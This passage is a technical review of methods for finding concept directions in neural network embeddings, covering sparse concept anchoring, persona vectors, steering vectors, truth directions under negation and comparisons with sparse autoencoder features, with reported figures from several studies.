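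Some concepts, such as "dog" and "animal", should remain related. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) therefore adds a constraint that preserves the relationship between a general concept and its subtypes. This requires the analyst to supply the hierarchy as well as the examples.

### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a concept's direction before training begins. Their networks scale every embedding to length one. For the few inputs labelled as showing the concept, training adds the penalty

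1 − u · v,

where *u* is the embedding and *v* is the chosen direction. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. Another term pushes embeddings apart if they are nearly identical, and the network is free to arrange everything else.

They tested this on small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They assigned "red" to the first axis and labelled only about 83 of the 96,064 colours drawn during training, or 0.09%. They deliberately made the labelling unreliable, so even pure red received a label only 8% of the time. In the network they selected, removing the component along the red axis raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28 but did not change the error for lime, purple or cyan.

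After red was assigned to an axis, the network also used the negative end of that axis for cyan, the opposite of red. Permanently deleting the axis by setting its weights to zero therefore left the network unable to reconstruct either colour. Adding terms that pushed all colours away from the axis early in training solved this problem, and deleting the axis then damaged red without affecting cyan.

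These are the best networks from 60 training runs for each design, and the deletion was much more selective in some runs than in others. Fraser and Wielopolski also had to change the strength of the penalties during training, because they found no fixed settings that worked. They have not yet tried the method on language models, where it is less clear which layer to constrain and how to label abstract concepts.

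The experiments also don't test correlated concepts, since the colours came from the whole range of combinations. If all the labelled examples of a concept also showed a confounder, the penalty would pull the combination of the two towards the chosen axis. Anchoring a concept during training therefore still requires matched examples.

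## Concept directions in language models

A language model computes a separate embedding for every token in a text, so an analyst has to choose which tokens' embeddings to use before computing a direction. The analyst also needs two sets of texts that differ in the concept and little else. This is hard because changing what a text conveys usually changes its vocabulary, length and tone too.

### Which token to use

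Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's embedding depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The embedding of "bar" is identical in both sentences because the words that distinguish the two meanings come after it. Someone looking for a "pub" direction would have to use the embedding of a later token.

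To score a text along a concept direction, one can use the embedding of its last token, which can draw on the whole text, or average over all its tokens. The average can hide a short passage. Suppose two emails have 200 tokens each. One contains a cruel sentence of ten tokens that each score 5 along a "cruel" direction, and the rest score 0. The other is slightly curt throughout, and every token scores 0.5. The averages are 0.25 and 0.5, so the curt email ranks as crueller. Ranking by the highest token score reverses the order.

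The highest token score favors longer texts, because they have more chances to produce an extreme value. With independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of 50 token scores is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) searches real text by ranking each text on a weighted sum of its upper quantiles, so short passages count but a single token can't usually decide the result.

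### The format of the prompt

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Some prompts included an instruction, some included five worked examples, and some already contained the answer. Directions for the same behaviour had average cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two types of prompt produced them. The lowest values came from comparing prompts with and without an answer. The embedding comes from the point where the model is about to answer if the prompt has no answer, but from the answer token itself if it does, where the model is already predicting what follows.

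Scherbakov and colleagues found much closer agreement. They presented the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and a chatbot's reply. Across three model families, the average cosine between directions from different formats was between 0.90 and 0.98. They averaged over hundreds of story tokens that were the same in every format, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies.

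The concepts that changed most with the format were about how a response is presented, such as verbosity, while "comforting versus tormenting" hardly changed. Estimating a direction in the format where it will be used is still safest. Scherbakov and colleagues did this, using chat-format directions for conversations and plain-text directions for web pages.

### Length, topic and vocabulary

In text, a direction can pick up unintended differences in length. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding rises by 0.01 with each successive token. If the rude responses are 50 tokens long and the polite ones 150, this coordinate averages about 0.26 in the rude set and 0.76 in the polite set. The direction for "rude" then has a component of −0.5 along that coordinate, so a short polite reply gets a higher rudeness score than a long polite one.

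Scherbakov and colleagues control for such differences by having a language model write stories in pairs. The model invents a shared setup, then writes one story that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, with the same characters, genre and language. They argue that comparing a concept with a named opposite also gives a clearer direction than comparing it with many other concepts. If "calm" is compared with the average of many emotions, most of them unpleasant, the result is largely a direction from unpleasant to pleasant.

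Pairing doesn't remove differences in vocabulary. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories where someone admits it and in none where someone hides it. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases separated the two sides of a typical pair almost perfectly. Its median *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was 0.986. If a direction sorts these stories well, that is therefore little evidence that it captures more than vocabulary.

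To test this, the researchers took ten concepts, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94–0.98 with the originals, but the cosine for "utilitarian push" was only 0.78. Replacing other words left the cosines at 0.98 or above.

For most of these concepts, this rules out dependence on a few giveaway words but not on the rest of the vocabulary, which may still separate the stories well. Running the word-frequency classifier on the altered stories would measure how well the remaining words separate them.

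### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic" (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The model under study writes its own examples. The procedure, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, starts from a description of the trait:

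1. Turn the description into opposing instructions and a set of questions that could bring out the trait. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
2. Ask the model each question under an instruction to show the trait and again under an instruction to show its opposite. A typical set has 20 questions and five versions of each instruction.
3. Have another language model score every response from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. Discard responses that score too low on either. The cutoff in *Persona Matters* (2026) is 50.
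4. Average the embeddings over each response's tokens. The mean-difference direction between the two sets of responses is the persona vector for that layer.
5. Choose a layer, usually near the middle of the network.
6. Project the embeddings of new text onto the vector to get its score.

The scores are mainly useful for monitoring whether further training shifts a model towards a trait, and for ranking training examples so that developers can remove the highest-scoring ones. For the ranking to be useful, the scores must predict how examples will affect the model, as well as detect the trait in the text. A villain's dialogue in a novel might score high for "evil" without making a model trained on it evil. To check the ranking, developers would have to train separate copies of the model on high-scoring and low-scoring examples, then compare how the copies behave.

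The direction can also reflect how the examples were made. If the instruction to be evil is still in the prompt when the analyst records the embeddings, the direction can partly represent having received that instruction. Running the finished responses through the model again without the instruction would remove this difference, but differences in length and style would remain.

Sometimes a model refuses to write the examples needed to extract a vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil responses, which left the positive set empty. A vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model still worked when the researchers added it to the original. The original model therefore had a usable direction, and the extraction failed because the model refused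 to write the examples.

Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and adding the vector raises the score by no more than 10 points. In both models, all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural. But a trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points, so a small gain doesn't show that the vector is wrong.

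*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's embeddings to change its output. Most follow-up studies use steering to judge persona vectors, but a vector that steers well may not rank texts well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the main training phase and could steer even the finished chatbot. Yet the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If embeddings varied equally in all directions, scores along two such vectors would have a correlation of 0.3, so they could rank the same texts quite differently.

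The kind of text used to extract the vector seems to matter less for steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives. Each vector raised evil behaviour in all three kinds of text, though the dialogue vector's effect on narratives was not statistically significant. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors remain effective when different language models write the opposing instructions.

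### A thousand directions from stories

Scherbakov and colleagues used their paired stories to estimate directions for 1,036 pairs of concepts, such as honesty and deception. Two language models wrote about 2 million stories in five languages and ten genres, for roughly $500 in total. The researchers computed the directions in six models with 8–9 billion parameters each. For each story, they averaged the embeddings of the tokens after the first 50, presumably because the opening often sets the scene before the contrast appears.

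The directions separated new stories well long before they were stable. These are the ranges of the medians across three models:

| Stories on each side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A direction estimated from only eight stories would be mostly arbitrary, even if its classification looked good. When the researchers split the full set of 1,000 stories per side in half, the directions estimated from the two halves had a cosine of 0.994–0.995.

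The directions also worked on stories in a language or genre that the researchers had left out of the estimate, and on stories by the other writing model. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. All of these stories were invented and followed the same plan, so detecting concepts in ordinary text is a harder test.

For that test, the researchers ranked 128,000 real chatbot exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. They kept the top 128 texts for each end of each direction, and another language model judged whether the highlighted passages expressed the concept. Between 49% and 54% of the texts passed, depending on the model and collection. Every direction had at least one passing text in every model.

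That last result is weaker than it sounds, because each pair of concepts had up to 512 candidate texts per model and needed only one success. The judge also knew which concept to look for, and even random directions can produce top examples with a convincing theme, as they did in BERT. The pass rate of about half is more informative, but to interpret it we need the rate for texts chosen at random or by random directions. The test also doesn't measure how often the directions miss a concept.

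The steering results are more convincing. At the best settings, responses averaged 1.18–1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the highest strength, however, steering Qwen3-8B towards the second concept in each pair made 47% of its responses repetitive.

Steering along concept directions can also weaken jailbreaks that append a meaningless-looking string to a harmful request. In one experiment, the safety-related directions that the string shifted most were selected, and the model was steered the opposite way. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.377 when steering along random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The effect therefore depends on which directions are chosen, not just on disturbing the model.

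In some of the paper's plots, Qwen3-8B's embeddings moved towards confidence near the end of correct solutions to maths and science problems but stayed near uncertainty in incorrect ones. These plots may mainly reflect question difficulty, because hard questions tend to produce both hesitant reasoning and wrong answers. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question would separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

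### Telling warmth from empathy

With so many concepts, some directions nearly coincide. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy versus indifference. The warmth direction's median cosine with the other 1,035 directions is 0.163.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether such neighbours are just two noisy estimates of the same direction by comparing the distance between them with the sampling error, both measured as the sine of the angle. Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, which gives a sine of √(1 − 0.943²) = 0.33. A typical split-half cosine in this model is about 0.995, which corresponds to about 0.9975 for the full set of stories, or a sine of 0.07. The gap between warmth and empathy is therefore nearly five times the typical error. For every concept in the three models they tested, the gap to its nearest neighbour was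 at least 2.4 times the estimated error for that concept.

So the two directions are different, but not necessarily because warmth differs from empathy. The difference could come from the situations or words that the writing models chose for each concept, since those would appear in both halves of the stories. A better test would use stories about warm people who don't understand others' feelings and cold people who do.

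If embeddings varied equally in all directions, the warmth score would also explain 0.943², or 89%, of the variation in the empathy score, so a plot that shows rising empathy would almost always show rising warmth too.

Many of the other directions overlap because they share a general contrast between good and bad. When each direction is scaled to length one, a single shared axis accounts for about 23–25% of their total squared length in each of the three model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for "earning trust versus breaking trust" has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis. A text that scores high for trust may therefore only be positive in tone. An analyst can check this by also scoring texts along a direction for positive versus negative sentiment.

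### Truth directions and negation

Truth is a useful test case because adding "not" to a statement reverses whether it is true but keeps most of its words. Suppose a layer records only whether two names belong together.

| Statement | Do the names belong together? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
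| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes |

A direction estimated from the first two statements would separate them perfectly but rank the last two in the wrong order. Its AUROC would be 1 on simple statements and 0 on negated ones. A direction with no information about truth would score about 0.5.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a truth classifier at each layer of a language model on simple factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, the classifiers were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind, but those from layers 4–10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. Classifiers from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

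Someone choosing a layer by its accuracy on simple statements would therefore have had no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 4. One possible explanation for the reversal is that early layers track whether the words fit together.

Adding negated statements to the examples is a sensible precaution, but it can't create a truth direction in a layer that doesn't have one. When the examples include all four statements in the table, "the names belong together" is equally common among the true and false ones, so it cancels out of the mean difference. If the layer stores only that property and the presence of "not", as two separate numbers, no linear classifier can separate true from false, because a statement is true when exactly one of the two holds. The analyst then needs a later layer or a non-linear detector.

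Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2024 that truth classifiers don't generalize to negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether this holds in general and suggests that generalization depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. A direction that works on negated statements can still fail on other changes of wording, so analysts need to test each kind of statement they plan to score.

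### Agreement among individual examples

A steering direction is an average over examples, and it can hide disagreement among them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures this disagreement for the 36 behaviours. Each example is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Subtracting the embedding for one answer from the embedding for the other gives a difference for each example, and the steering direction is the average of these differences.

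Steering made the model less likely to choose the intended answer on about a third of questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed the same way. The study measures agreement as the average cosine between each individual difference and the steering direction *v*. If all the differences Δᵢ have the same length *L*, this is

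average of (Δᵢ · v) / (L‖v‖) = (v · v) / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖ / L,

because the average of the Δᵢ is *v* itself. When the differences disagree, they partly cancel and *v* becomes short. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as *v*, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5. For the hardest ones, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below about 0.25.

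More examples wouldn't fix this. If 500 differences were independent noise, the average cosine would be only about 1/√500, or 0.04. The directions for the hardest behaviours therefore probably reflect a real average difference, but they describe few individual examples well. The temperature example is an extreme case, since the differences for feverish and dangerously cold patients cancel completely.

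Steering also tended to work better when the two sets of answers were more separated along *v*. Both measures come from the examples that define the direction, so an analyst can compute them before steering the model. But the study covers only one older model and questions with two fixed answers, so it doesn't show how well either measure predicts success in open-ended conversations.

High agreement can also result from the wording of the prompts. Adding the same instruction to every prompt made the individual differences agree much more closely, and directions from just ten pairs were already very stable. Yet these directions didn't steer better than the others on average. Agreement probably rose because the instruction adds a similar component to every difference, whatever the question. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one type of prompt than for choosing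 between types of prompt.

### Comparison with feature dictionaries

Every direction so far requires someone to name a concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a dictionary of thousands of features from unlabelled text and describes each embedding as a combination of a few of them. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for adding it back. Jørgensen and Hansen relate these two vectors to Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns. Another language model then usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it.

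*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such dictionaries with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Methods that needed examples received 144 per concept. The steering scores use the same kind of 0–2 scale as the story experiments.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
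| dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The mean difference and the linear classifier detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference is more than twice as good at steering. This fits the distinction between encoding and decoding directions. However, prompting the model to include the concept steers it far better than any of the directions.

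The dictionary's low detection score is mostly due to its features' automatic labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the mean difference's score. Many features therefore detect something useful, but their labels often don't describe it well enough.

Word counts score 0.914 on the detection test, which suggests that the test is fairly easy. A method may also score well by recognizing which model wrote a text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones. The harder negatives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same words in another sense, limit this advantage. Having one model write all the examples would remove it.

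Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut the steering results. They matched dictionary features to the topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering with features came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained worse than prompting. They didn't test whether the features detect concepts as well as mean differences do. Because their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, it shows that some features have a strong effect that fits a human label, but not that the dictionary contains a feature for every concept an analyst might want to study.
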